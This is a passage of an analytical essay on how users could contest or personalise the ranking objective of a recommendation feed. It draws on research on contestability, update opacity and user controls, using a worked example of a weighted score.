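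Hildebrandt therefore calls for "agonistic machine learning", borrowing a term from political theorists who see continuing disagreement as healthy for democracy. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore and enable alternative ways of modelling the same person or event, and take account of the views of the people affected. She extends the demand to the "ground truth", the answers that designers treat as correct when they test a system. These often come from surveys, and people answer surveys wrongly or change their minds. Meta relied on survey answers to check its guesses about Reels viewers.

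Her proposal sets no obvious limit on how many models to build, though there are endless ways to model a person and each model costs money. A limited version is easier to defend. Hildebrandt endorses a recommendation by Hofman, Sharma and Watts that researchers declare all their design choices and report results on several measures, so that they can't pick only the flattering one. The operator of Mia's feed could likewise publish its rankings at w = 0.5 as well as at 0.9, and a new model's results on viewers' later judgements as well as on watch time.

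If an operator won't cooperate, outsiders can try to work out its model. Hildebrandt calls this counter-profiling, which means using data mining on those who profile others. Suppose some users have obtained the predictions about themselves but not the weight w. Mia's feed puts A above B, so w must be above 2/3. Another member's feed puts video D above video C. It predicts a 0.52 chance that he finishes C and a 0.10 chance that he finds it worth his time. For D, the chances are 0.50 and 0.48, so D can lead only if w is below 0.95. Together the two users know that w lies between about 0.67 and 0.95, which neither could have learned alone, and more pairs would narrow the range. The method assumes that everyone has the same w, so it fails if the operator is testing a different w on one of them.

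Delacroix and Veale doubt that closing such a knowledge gap is enough. Most tools for explaining algorithms, they note, simplify one piece of software until a person can understand it. But when people form impressions of each other, each also anticipates how the other will read them and adjusts. Hildebrandt proposed counter-profiling with this mutual anticipation in mind, and tools that only explain a model do little to restore it. Mia could know w and every prediction about her and still face a system that has ranked her next video before she has decided what she wants. Delacroix and Veale are right that knowledge alone won't change the ranking, but a group that has narrowed down the possible values of w can now at least name what it objects to.

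### What outsiders learned from Twitter and X

Twitter's release of its ranking code in 2023 was an unusually large disclosure for an operator. Outsiders such as the Knight First Amendment Institute could see which responses the formula counted, whether each raised or lowered a post's score, and by how much. But Twitter withheld the trained models and their training data. In terms of the example, readers got w but not the 0.60, so they could not work out how the feed would rank two posts for a particular person.

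The weights are also easy to misread, because what the formula favours in practice depends on how common each response is. Suppose a formula gives a reply a weight of 75 and a like a weight of 0.5. If the chance of a reply is 0.1 per cent and the chance of a like is 15 per cent, each adds 0.075 to the score, even though the weight for a reply is 150 times as large.

The code that X published in 2026 doesn't show how much weight the company will give its new prediction of viewing time relative to the other signals. Reading the formula would not have revealed the double counting in X's iPhone app either, because an app can feed wrong numbers into a correct, public formula. Readers also can't confirm from the published code alone that X is running the same version. To confirm that, an auditor needs access to the live system, including its measurements.

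### Trade secrets and gaming

One of operators' two main reasons for keeping ranking systems closed is commercial. Yeung notes that trade secrecy typically protects these algorithms, and a company that has spent years improving its predictions has a fair claim to keep rivals from copying them. But this argument is much stronger for the trained models than for the objective. A competitor who learned that w is 0.9 would gain little without the data and models that produce the predictions, and could probably have guessed that the feed favours finishing. The system's predictions about Mia are of little use to a rival either. Where details have commercial value, the operator can show them to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Hildebrandt points out that even European data protection law, which gives weight to trade secrets, does not treat them as grounds for refusing all information.

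The other reason for secrecy is that creators could game the objective. Once they know that finishing a video counts for 0.9, they have a reason to make videos shorter or hold back the interesting part until the last second. If this raises the chance of finishing from 0.60 to 0.80, the video's score goes up by 0.18, but viewers may be no happier. Secrecy reduces this problem to some extent but doesn't remove it, because creators can see which of their videos do well and copy the pattern. Full-time creators have more time for this than viewers do, so secrecy may leave viewers the least informed people involved.

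How much creators can gain also depends on the objective. At w = 0.5, the same trick would add only 0.10, and if viewers resented it, the other half of the score would fall. An operator that fears gaming should therefore ask whether its proxy is worth protecting. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the signals used to detect spam and fake accounts, because disclosing them would help attackers, while Mia would learn almost nothing about what the feed is for.

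### After an update

Even if Mia gets everything in the last row of the table, she can understand only the version of the system it describes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduces the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic program. After an update, she enters the same details for a second, relevantly identical patient and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be less accurate, since retraining on more data can reduce accuracy. She could not learn what had changed from an explanation of the second diagnosis alone.

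People who use a system regularly learn when to trust it, and an update can invalidate what they have learned. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates caused sharp drops in the joint performance of people and the systems advising them. Performance recovered only as users adjusted to the new version.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose that operators disclose only changes above a threshold. The operator would track a profile of the system's trustworthiness, covering more than its accuracy, and tell each group of users when a change was large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley reject announcing every change because users would be overwhelmed by notices about changes that make no difference to them. At the rate Yeung reports for Facebook, Mia would get more than a hundred notices a year from one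 service. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject silence, which leaves people relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect, and halting updates, which would let the system's performance decay.

They focus mainly on professional settings such as medicine, where users have defined tasks and somebody already has a duty to monitor the system. On a feed it is harder to say which changes matter. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.85 leaves video A ahead of video B, by 0.54 to 0.43. Lowering it to 0.6 puts B ahead, by 0.48 to 0.44. The smaller change might be enough to reverse the order of another pair. An operator could measure the share of rankings each update reverses and announce updates above a certain threshold, but whoever sets that threshold decides which changes users hear about.

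Even a careful rule about weights would not cover some updates. For example, the operator might start counting a video as finished once the viewer has watched 80 per cent of it. The published value of w would still be 0.9 and the notice would still be accurate, but the feed's objective would have changed slightly. Mia could not tell whether her feed had changed because of the new definition, a new prediction about her or her own recent behaviour.

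## Building a way to contest the objective

Even if Mia's operator told her the value of w, every prediction about her and every important update, her feed would stay the same. What a complaint can achieve depends on which part of the system she challenges.

### The output, the user model and the objective

An output is one result, such as video A at the top of Mia's feed, and it depends on the user model and the objective. Mia could contest any of the three, and so could users of other systems. A HeartSteps user might object to a prompt that came at a bad moment, to the app's estimate of how she responds to prompts, or to the researchers' decision to reward steps. Someone using a chatbot with memory might object to a reply, to a stored note about her, or to the kinds of reply the operator rewarded in training.

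Suppose the feed predicts a 0.20 chance that Mia will find video B worth her time, when the figure should be 0.60. She complains, and the operator corrects it. At w = 0.9, the correction raises B's score from 0.38 to 0.42, still well below A's 0.56. Even a prediction of 1.00 would raise B's score only to 0.46, because that prediction has a weight of 0.1.

Mia might instead persuade the operator to lower w to 0.5 while the wrong prediction stays in place. That wouldn't help either.

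| Chance that B is worth her time | Scores at w = 0.9 | Scores at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (wrong) | A 0.56, B 0.38 | A 0.40, B 0.30 |
| 0.60 (corrected) | A 0.56, B 0.42 | A 0.40, B 0.50 |

She needs both changes. Once the operator has corrected this prediction, only a challenge to w can put B first, unless some of the feed's other predictions about her are also wrong. For example, if her real chance of finishing B were 0.60 instead of 0.40, correcting that too would be enough.

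A customer service team can hide a video for Mia or correct her profile without affecting anyone else, but changing w re-ranks the feed of everyone who shares it, including people who like their feeds as they are. An operator could therefore run a complaints department that promptly corrects every mistaken profile but has no power to change w.

### Appeals after the fact

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied how organisations imagine contestation would work. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on a set of ethical principles for AI, including one that people should be able to challenge an algorithm that affects them. The paper analysed 65 published submissions that mentioned this idea, from companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals.

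Most submissions treated contestation as an appeal after the fact and proposed the channels people already use to dispute human decisions, from internal complaints to ombudsmen and courts. Only a few considered building a means of challenge into the system itself. Academics and businesses wrote most of the submissions, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants, but many of the organisations behind them may one day have to run such procedures.

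Together, the submissions describe a sequence of steps. An organisation makes a decision, tells the person about it and how to contest it, and explains it well enough for her to judge whether to do so. She asks for a review, someone carries it out, and she receives a new outcome, which she may be able to contest in turn.

Appeals can work badly even when there is a clear decision to contest. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about how platforms review and remove content. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never getting a reply.

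An appeal can also overturn a system's output and leave the rule that produced it in place. For four years the Australian government used an automated system, known as robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people debt notices. The government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required it to prove that they did. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole system, yet the government kept using it. Only after a class action did the government concede that the system was unlawful and agree to refund the payments. Many of those affected had never contested their notices. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Lyons and colleagues cite, governments have even pointed to their appeals processes as a reason not to reform such systems.

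### What counts as grounds

Mia needs evidence to win an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what evidence should lead an organisation to reverse a decision. One of its main examples is a bank that refuses a loan. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will. It therefore estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from details such as income and debts, and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if her true details, correctly assessed, put her chance of repaying above the threshold.

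Explanations of a model supply weaker evidence than many researchers have hoped. LIME, a widely used tool, approximates the model around one person's case with a simple formula, which shows what pushes the result up or down. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval. This looks like a mistake, so she may think she has won her case. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among people with similar details, so the bank may still have judged her correctly. They reach much the same conclusion about two other common kinds of explanation.

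Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is wrong data, such as a court judgment against somebody with the same name, provided that correcting it would change the result. The second is evidence the system never considered, such as early drafts of an essay from a student whose school accuses her of cheating. The third, which they call predictive multiplicity, is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank could have trained a hundred models on the same data with equal justification, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong, depending on whether she deserves the loan, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people about such disagreement, showing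 them the data held about them, letting them test what the model would do with other inputs, and allowing them to submit further evidence.

Much of this would help Mia contest the wrong prediction of 0.20. She might show that the feed had counted her sister's viewing as hers, or that she had recommended several videos like B to friends. But Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold organisations to their own principles and set aside challenges to those principles. They describe the choice of τ as an ethical decision the bank must make, and w is the same kind of choice. Even if Mia proved everything their framework asks for, B could still score 0.42 and A could still rank first.

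They also assume that the two sides broadly want the same thing, and they leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict. A bank gains from lending to someone who will repay, but an operator that earns money from viewing time may earn less if Mia gets the feed she wants.

Mia needs a standard from outside the system to challenge w. Henin and Le Métayer proposed in 2021 that people should be able to contest decisions by appealing to norms, and that organisations should justify their decisions in the same way. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on this work to argue that an explanation should cover why a decision is good as well as how the system reached it. Without an outside standard, an operator could defend w = 0.9 by showing that people finish more videos than they would at 0.5, which is what a high w rewards.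 If the operator has promised a feed that people will be glad they used, Mia can ask how many users are glad at each value of w.

Henin and Le Métayer also designed Algocate, an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical statement of the relevant norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, which organisations could rarely supply. This is a serious problem for software, but it matters less for a panel of people, who can weigh arguments about what a feed is for without first writing down every norm.

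### A stream with no decision to appeal

The sequence in the Australian submissions starts with a decision, and the right to contest in European data protection law also applies to a decision. But a feed makes a stream of choices rather than a single decision. If Mia watches 100 videos a day, it chooses 36,500 videos for her in a year, and she could not read a notice about each choice, let alone appeal it.

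No single ranking would qualify for review either. The submissions supported contestability for decisions with a significant impact on a person, though many asked who would define "significant". Unlike a refused loan, one badly chosen video will never meet that test, even if a year of them takes far more of Mia's time than she would have chosen to give.

Mia also has less information than a loan applicant, who at least knows that the bank turned her down. If the feed never shows her video B, she won't know that B was a candidate. The mistaken prediction of 0.20 can then persist, because it helps to hide B and Mia can't report that a video she never saw was worth watching. The usual remedies also work less well for Mia, because an operator can't give her back her evening, whereas a bank can later approve a loan that it wrongly refused.

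Parts of these systems do fit the older model. A chatbot's stored note about a user is a definite record that she can read and dispute. When a platform removes a creator's video or suspends an account, it makes a decision that clearly affects an identifiable person.

People can contest an objective because setting it involves decisions. Somebody set the parameter w to 0.9 on a particular day, for reasons they could state, and may have changed it since. That decision, like a decision to count a video as finished after 80 per cent of its length, matters more than any single ranking that follows from it. The people affected can contest such decisions without identifying a ranking that harmed them.

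It would still help Mia to know how the choice has affected her. The operator could send her a monthly statement comparing her feed with the one she would have had at another value of w. If 900 of the 3,000 videos the feed picked for her in a month would have been different at w = 0.5, she could contest the month as a whole. The comparison would be imperfect, because the other feed would also have changed her behaviour, and no calculation from past data can fully capture that.

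### Making the system open to challenge

Marco Almada argued in 2019 that appeals come too late, because designers make important decisions long before a system produces its first output. According to Lyons and colleagues, his "contestability by design" would bring a representative sample of affected people into the design process to identify risks before anyone was harmed. He also suggested that a trusted outside algorithm could automatically review decisions. Almada is wary of relying on a person to approve a system's results at the last stage. Such a person is a weak safeguard if she has no authority to depart from the results, or has only the information the system provides.

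In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan criticise approaches that treat a challenge as exceptional and make users take it to a separate appeals process. In a contestable system, users would question and correct the results as they worked, and the system would learn from them. One of their examples is software that helps lawyers pick out relevant documents for a lawsuit. They describe contestable design as a research agenda that has not yet produced a settled set of techniques.

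Unlike a lawyer, Mia has no training to spot mistakes in such software, no professional duty to look for them and no client who pays for her time. A feed already lets users object during use with the "not interested" button, but this changes only the predictions. To contest the objective, Mia would need a button that meant something like "you were right that I'd finish this, and I wish you hadn't shown it to me". That response accepts the prediction but disputes the priority, so the operator would have to send it to whoever sets w.

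Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research on contestable AI from 2016 to 2021 and combined its recommendations into a preliminary framework of five features and six practices. The table applies the features to Mia's feed.

| Feature | Example in Mia's feed | Could it change w? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system, run by an outside body, flags rankings it disagrees with | Only if the outside body can question priorities as well as predictions |
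| Interactive control | Mia corrects a prediction or adds information about herself | Only if the operator makes w one of the controls |
| Explanations | She learns why A came first and why the operator thinks that is a good result | No, but they can give her grounds |
| Human review | A member of staff considers her objection | Yes, if the reviewer has authority over w |
| Tools for scrutiny | Public documents trace w back to the feed's stated purpose | No, but outsiders can use them to build a case |

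The practices are for the people who develop and run the system. Before launch, they assess possible harms, test the system thoroughly, and debate with those affected different ways of modelling people. The idea for this debate comes from Hildebrandt's agonistic machine learning. After launch, they monitor the system's performance. They also teach users how it works and give outside bodies a role in checking it. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can become "participation theater". An operator could adopt most of this framework and still leave w unchanged, because the framework does not require anyone in particular to have power over the objective.

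### From a notice to a change of design

A procedure for contesting the objective can combine these proposals in six steps: notice, grounds, a forum, a reasoned reply, a remedy and a way for repeated complaints to lead to a design change.

The notice should explain the operator's choice of w, the reasons for it and how to object. The operator should issue a new notice when it changes w or redefines finishing. The notice can be short, since users need to learn only that the operator has made a choice and that they can dispute it.

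The procedure should accept complaints on several grounds. Mia might argue that a prediction is wrong, or that the app measures finishing incorrectly, as X's iPhone app did when it counted viewing time twice. She might also argue that w = 0.9 does not serve the operator's stated purpose, or that the purpose itself is bad. A complaints form that listed only the first two grounds would leave her no way to contest the objective. To help people build a case, Alfrink and colleagues suggest giving them test versions of the system, where they can change the inputs and see how the outputs change. This can work even if the operator won't disclose the system's rules. In a test version, Mia could set w to 0.5 and see that B moves to the top.

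The forum must include someone who can change w. Alfrink and colleagues stress that reviewers need both the authority and the ability to change earlier decisions, which rules out most customer service teams. An internal panel with a senior product manager on it would have that power, but it would be judging its own employer. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, doubts that a company whose interests differ from its users' can give them a fair process. An outside body would be more independent, but it would need access to the system and the power to bind the operator. In its submission to the Australian consultation, Deakin University suggested that challenges to an algorithm's design might require new institutions. Adobe said in its submission that even internal reviews could burden small businesses, so it would make sense to begin with operators that have millions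 of users.

Researchers disagree about whether software could write the reply. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues that machines should be able to explain their reasoning step by step, assess the grounds of a challenge and change how they make decisions if it succeeds. Sarra, as reported by Alfrink and colleagues, holds instead that contestation is an exchange of arguments, and that a computer can explain how it reached a result but not why that result is right. The first view is plausible for a challenge to the user model, since software could find the sister's viewing history, correct the 0.20 and rank the videos again. But when Mia asks why finishing should count nine times as much as being glad she watched, she is asking about somebody's priorities, and that person should answer. The reply might be that a lower w would cost the company advertising revenue.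 She may not like this reason, but she can argue with it, which she couldn't do if the company only thanked her for her feedback.

Lyons and colleagues list a new decision, compensation and a reversal of the effects among the possible remedies. For a contested objective, the obvious remedy is to change w. If the forum isn't sure that Mia is right, it could order a trial of w = 0.5 on a random group of users and publish how many of them found their videos worthwhile. If it keeps w at 0.9, it should give its reasons and set a date for reviewing the decision.

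The last step, using complaints to improve the design, is easy to get wrong. Alfrink and colleagues recommend treating appeals and corrections as feedback on the whole decision-making process, and mention that developers can sometimes connect them to the reward from which a system learns. In a feed, this would mean predicting the chance that a user will complain about a video and subtracting it from the video's score, much as Twitter's 2023 formula did with the chance of a "not interested" response. Mia would then see fewer videos like A. But the penalty would depend on how likely each user is to complain, so the feed could keep showing A to people who regret watching it just as much but never write in. Mia's objection to w would also have been reduced to another prediction in the score, with a weight chosen by the operator. To avoid this, the operator should sort complaints by what they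 contest, publish how many concern the objective, and pass those on to the people who can change it.

These proposals contain little evidence on how such appeals work in practice. Alfrink and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Vaccaro and colleagues to recommend that appeals include easily understood documentation of how the system makes decisions, and that the process help people learn enough to make their case. This advice is sensible for any appeal and probably essential for one about the objective, because few people have ever had to put into words what they think a feed should aim at.

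### Comparing feeds side by side

Mia may find it hard to object to w = 0.9 if she has never seen an alternative. Delacroix has proposed a remedy called "ensemble contestability", which the University of Birmingham's *Challenging the algorithms that harm us* describes as highlighting the results of "phantom" systems alongside those of the real one. Netflix, for example, could show viewers how it compiles their recommendations and which titles a different recommender would have suggested. In fields such as health, justice and education, people would see what differently trained algorithms would have produced.

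This differs from the disagreement among models that Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report. Their hundred models all come from the same process and have the same objective, so when they give different results for an applicant, some of them must be wrong. Delacroix's alternatives can differ in what their designers were trying to achieve. The feed puts A first at w = 0.9 and B first at w = 0.5, and neither ranking contains an error. In a proposal for chatbots in *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix (2025) similarly separates uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty about how to interpret something, which remains open to dispute. More information could reduce uncertainty about whether Mia would like B, but how much her liking it should count is closer to a question of interpretation.

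Delacroix makes the proposal partly because she worries that people may lose the habit of questioning such systems. In *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* (2022), she argues that a system people can interpret today may be harder to interpret in five or ten years, because society changes and people change with it. Practices such as law and medicine depend on people continuing to call for better ways of doing things. Explaining one output does little to keep people doing this, but regular contact with alternatives might. Researchers could test this by comparing people who have used a side-by-side display for a year with people who haven't.

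In *Ensemble Contestability*, Delacroix says the aim is to encourage collective as well as individual contestation over time. In a feed, the display would address one difficulty of having no decision to appeal, because Mia would learn that B existed. It could also give users a common proposal. Without it, ten thousand dissatisfied people might each complain about different videos. If they had all seen the same alternative feed and preferred it, they could ask for that feed.

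Running the alternatives need not take much computation, because a feed with a different w can use the same predictions and add them up differently. A separately trained model would take more. Deciding who chooses which alternatives to display is harder. If an operator showed Mia her feed at w = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it would appear generous, but A would come first in all three because w is above 2/3. She would conclude that the ranking was beyond dispute. Delacroix's 2025 proposal partly answers this with what she calls "tinkerability", which allows communities to experiment with a system's configuration themselves. A group that could enter its own values of w would soon find where the order changes. The operator could still ignore what the group found, so the group also needs a forum where it can contest the objective.

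### Who does the complaining

A procedure like this puts a heavy burden on the people it is meant to protect. They have to notice a problem, understand it, write a complaint and wait for an answer, and those with the least time, money or education are least likely to do this. Several of the Australian submissions raised this worry, and one from a forum at the consultancy KPMG argued that the burden shouldn't fall only on victims. With a feed, users also have little to gain from complaining. Mia might spend an hour on a complaint about w, and if she won, nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Most users will sensibly spend the hour on something else, and an operator could then cite the lack of complaints as evidence that everyone is content.

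One answer is to let an organisation complain on behalf of many people. Some submissions supported class actions because these cost each person less than going to court alone, and because a system is more likely to affect people as members of a group. Others wanted lawyers, public bodies and other groups to be allowed to act for the people affected. The privacy regulator in the state of Victoria suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in future should also have the right to contest it. Alfrink and colleagues add that publishing individual appeals would let people compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

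Acting through an organisation suits challenges to the objective particularly well. One well-prepared case is enough for everyone who shares the same w, whereas an organisation acting for a thousand people with mistaken profiles must examine a thousand files. The organisation could also employ someone who understands ranking formulas. However, it may not speak for everyone. The print workers' union in UTOPIA did little for the typists, and a viewers' association might ask for a lower w without considering the creators who earn their living from videos that people finish.

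Another answer is a threshold that triggers a review automatically, so that nobody has to bring a case. A simple version would count complaints, but even a low threshold can require widespread regret. Suppose the operator must review w when 1 per cent of users complain about it in a year, and only one in fifty of the people who regret what they watch complains. Half of all users would have to regret their viewing to trigger a review. Organised campaigns could also inflate the count, and the operator would have a reason to make complaining difficult.

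A threshold based on a random survey would avoid most of these problems. The operator, or preferably an outside body, would regularly ask a sample of users whether the videos they had finished were worth their time. If the share who said no rose above an agreed level, the company would have to defend its objective in a review before the forum. The survey would reach people who never complain, and each would answer only one question. Meta already asks Reels viewers a similar question, though it uses the answers to improve its predictions.

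## Letting each user set the objective

Even a fair review of w ends with one value for everyone, including people who liked their feeds as they were. An individual control avoids this conflict by letting Mia have 0.5 while her sister keeps 0.9, and neither has to persuade a panel.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

What Mia watches doesn't always show what she wants, because people often do things on impulse that they don't want on reflection. An operator therefore can't assume that her viewing makes a control unnecessary. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users who act on such impulses in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The platform in their model tries to give users as much benefit as possible, but it can observe only their engagement.

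A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a platform can go wrong. Suppose Mia's reflective side decides whether to open the app and her impulsive side decides when to stop. The first ten minutes are worth 10 points to her on reflection. Every minute after that subtracts half a point, because she would rather be doing something else.

| Version of the feed | Minutes per evening | Value to Mia on reflection |
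|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 7 |
| Second | 22 | 4 |
| Third | 28 | 1 |
| Fourth | 32, until she deletes the app | −1 |

Viewing time rises with every version until Mia leaves altogether. In the full model, too, changes to a platform steadily raise engagement and then cause users to go "cold turkey". Some users in the model also have long sessions and get very little out of them.

More viewing can also be good for users. If the operator found better videos that gave Mia good reason to stay for twenty minutes, her viewing time and her benefit would both rise. Kleinberg and his colleagues show that the effect on users depends on how the content changes, and an operator can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of change has happened. Their result is theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how many of an operator's users are like Mia.

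It does suggest two rules for a control. Mia should be able to set w when she isn't watching videos, and the setting should stay in place when her clicks contradict it. Even at w = 0.5, she will sometimes finish a video like A. The feed can use that to update its predictions about her, but if it also moves w back towards 0.9, it puts her impulses ahead of the choice she made on reflection. Her reflective choices can also be wrong, and the feed may have shaped them too, so the operator could reasonably ask her after a month whether she still wants 0.5.

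### What the control can change

A control can offer only objectives that the system measures or predicts. Because the feed already predicts both whether Mia will finish a video and whether she will be glad she watched it, she can weigh one against the other. But no value of w will express a wish to be in bed by eleven. HeartSteps could let people balance steps against enjoyment only if it asked them how they felt about walking. The operator therefore limits the choice of objectives when it decides what to measure, before any user sees a setting.

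It can limit the choice further through the range. A slider that runs from 0.7 to 1.0 looks like a real choice, but like the side-by-side feeds at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it can never put video B first. In general, two videos change places at

w = g / (f + g)

where f is one video's advantage in the chance that she finishes it, and g is the other's advantage in the chance that she finds it worth her time. For A and B, f is 0.20 and g is 0.40, which gives 2/3. The slider from 0.7 to 1.0 can reorder only those pairs in which g is more than about 2.3 times f. Some pairs will meet that condition, so the operator could truthfully say that the slider changes the feed. It would be more informative to publish the share of rankings that differ between the slider's two ends.

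Even a slider with the full range can seem broken. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change the order of A and B, but moving it just below 2/3 reverses it. A preview of the top few videos at each setting would help Mia find where the ranking changes.

A switch between 0.9 and 0.5 is simpler and gets her video B in one tap, but the operator chose both settings. European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and this option is also a switch.

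Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, tested more elaborate controls with 19 people, using a clickable mock-up of TikTok. One set let participants decide how much the feed relied on each of five kinds of data, including demographics and search history. A slider called "Adventure" mixed in random videos. "Personal Modes" let them save named groups of settings, such as one for work and another for relaxing. When the researchers asked which single feature they would keep, seven people chose Adventure and seven chose Personal Modes.

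In Mia's feed, the data controls would change the predictions about her but not the weights w. The modes come closer to letting users choose the objective. Twelve participants liked them because they saved time, but seven thought ready-made modes were an easier start than building their own. That is understandable, but it means that whoever designs the modes chooses the weights, rather than the user.

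### Feeds supplied by someone else

Mia could also get her ranking from a third party. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built. A viewers' association might offer Mia a feed with w at 0.5, and a film club might offer one that ignores finishing. She would be choosing whom to trust, which many people find easier than choosing a number, and the operator couldn't confine her to values above 0.7.

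She would still depend on the operator for data. If the operator shared its videos but not its predictions, the association would have to make its own predictions, which would require her viewing history. Two organisations would then hold that history, and she may not have wanted even one to have it.

*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) describes a film recommender that could reduce this problem. It keeps each person's viewing history on her own device and trains a small model there. The device sends a server only the changes to the model, with random noise added to make it hard to infer her tastes from them. The server averages the changes from all users and sends back an improved model. This technique is called federated learning. With such a system, Mia could in principle load the association's ranking rule onto her phone without showing the association what she had watched.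 Slokom and Bellogin did not test this, because the only rules they offered users were two of their own.

An outside feed also has its own objective. If advertising pays for it, its w may drift upwards for the same reasons the operator's did.

### Whether people use the settings

In surveys and interviews, people say they want more control. *Agency Aspirations* (2024) reports on 211 people in Britain aged 16 to 34, who generally wanted more say over how media companies personalise their news. The researchers then built a fictional news recommender and tested it in 2023 with 16 people. It recorded how they handled a series of stories, assigned each person one of 16 "news personality types", such as "The Loyal Scroller", and chose a newsfeed to match. When offered the chance to change their type, seven of the 16 participants did.

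The paper treats this as a gap between what people intend and what they do. But some of the nine may have kept their type because they thought it was right. A better test would count how many people leave a profile unchanged after saying it is wrong.

In the second half of the experiment, the recommender kept tracking participants' behaviour. When someone's behaviour differed enough from their type, the system notified them that it was overriding that type. The researchers included this feature to provoke discussion. It replaced the type of all 16 participants, including the seven who had just chosen theirs, in sessions that averaged about ten minutes. A commercial feed that let behaviour override users' settings would do so less visibly.

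Few of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed had explored the settings in the apps they already used. Some didn't expect the settings to help, others couldn't find them, and one didn't know they existed. Nine tried to "train" the feed instead by deliberately clicking on some things and not on others. This takes more effort than moving a slider, so people who don't use the settings may still care what they see.

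Slokom and Bellogin ran their film recommender for 53 days in early 2026. Its 22 users changed their settings 248 times, or about eleven times each on average. But these users were volunteers in a study, and the settings also covered things like the display and the explanations, so the total doesn't show how often they changed the objective.

If most users of a commercial feed leave w alone, the default remains their objective. If one user in twenty moves w from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rest keep 0.9, the average falls only to 0.88. In an experiment on advance directives by Loewenstein and colleagues, defaults influenced even choices about medical care, so the operator shouldn't treat an untouched setting as approval.

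A user also can't avoid the choice by ignoring it. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services* (König, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in a person's email. Its designers can make it miss fewer meetings if they accept more false alarms, or the reverse, so a user who leaves the setting alone still accepts one balance between the two errors. The operator of Mia's feed could ask new users to choose between two sample feeds when they sign up. It could also let a random group try each value of w for a month, ask which they would keep, and make the more popular value the default.

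### What happens when people use them

Settings might make people's feeds worse, for instance by letting them shut out views they dislike. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this question with American voters. The researchers recruited participants in late 2021, so the recommender they studied was older and simpler than today's.

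The 102 participants each rated 30 political articles, which took about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had two sliders for each of eleven topics, such as taxes and immigration. One set how much of the topic they saw, and the other set how liberal or conservative the articles were. The system took them to the sliders after every five articles, so the experiment did not test whether people would look for the sliders on their own.

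Each article's score gave 40 per cent of the weight to a model trained on the participant's votes and 60 per cent to how well the article fitted her stated interests and politics. Participants could change their stated interests and politics with the sliders, but the researchers fixed the two weights, which are this system's closest equivalent to w.

Liu and colleagues scored how extreme each person's top 200 articles were, from 0 (neutral) to 2. They then divided people into three groups by where they had started.

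| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Among people with sliders, those who started with fairly extreme news moved towards the centre, while those who started with moderate news moved slightly away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot". Each row compares only about 34 people, and none of the three differences between the groups passes the paper's stricter threshold, which allows for testing several measures at once. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that sliders let people move towards or away from the centre as they wish.

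The range of political views in people's recommendations narrowed by almost the same amount in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sliders' design may be partly responsible, because each stance slider sets an average. A reader who wants both liberal and conservative articles about taxes can only put the slider in the middle, as would a reader who wants only centrist articles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interface didn't let people ask for variety within a topic, and that one that did might overwhelm users.

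Users in Slokom and Bellogin's study could ask directly for variety by switching from a ranking based on their tastes to one that mixed 60 per cent genre-diverse titles with 40 per cent personalised ones. They clicked on 65.37 per cent of recommendations in the personalised ranking and 62.07 per cent in the mixed one. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have the choice.

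This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They report no significance test. If the two modes shared the study's 1,867 recommendations equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, even before accounting for all the clicks coming from 22 people. More importantly, clicks are the kind of evidence Kleinberg and his colleagues warn against. Somebody who switches to the diverse mode to broaden her tastes may well click less, because unfamiliar films are less immediately tempting, and still be glad she switched. The time people chose to spend in each mode would be better evidence of which one they wanted.

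### Feeling in control

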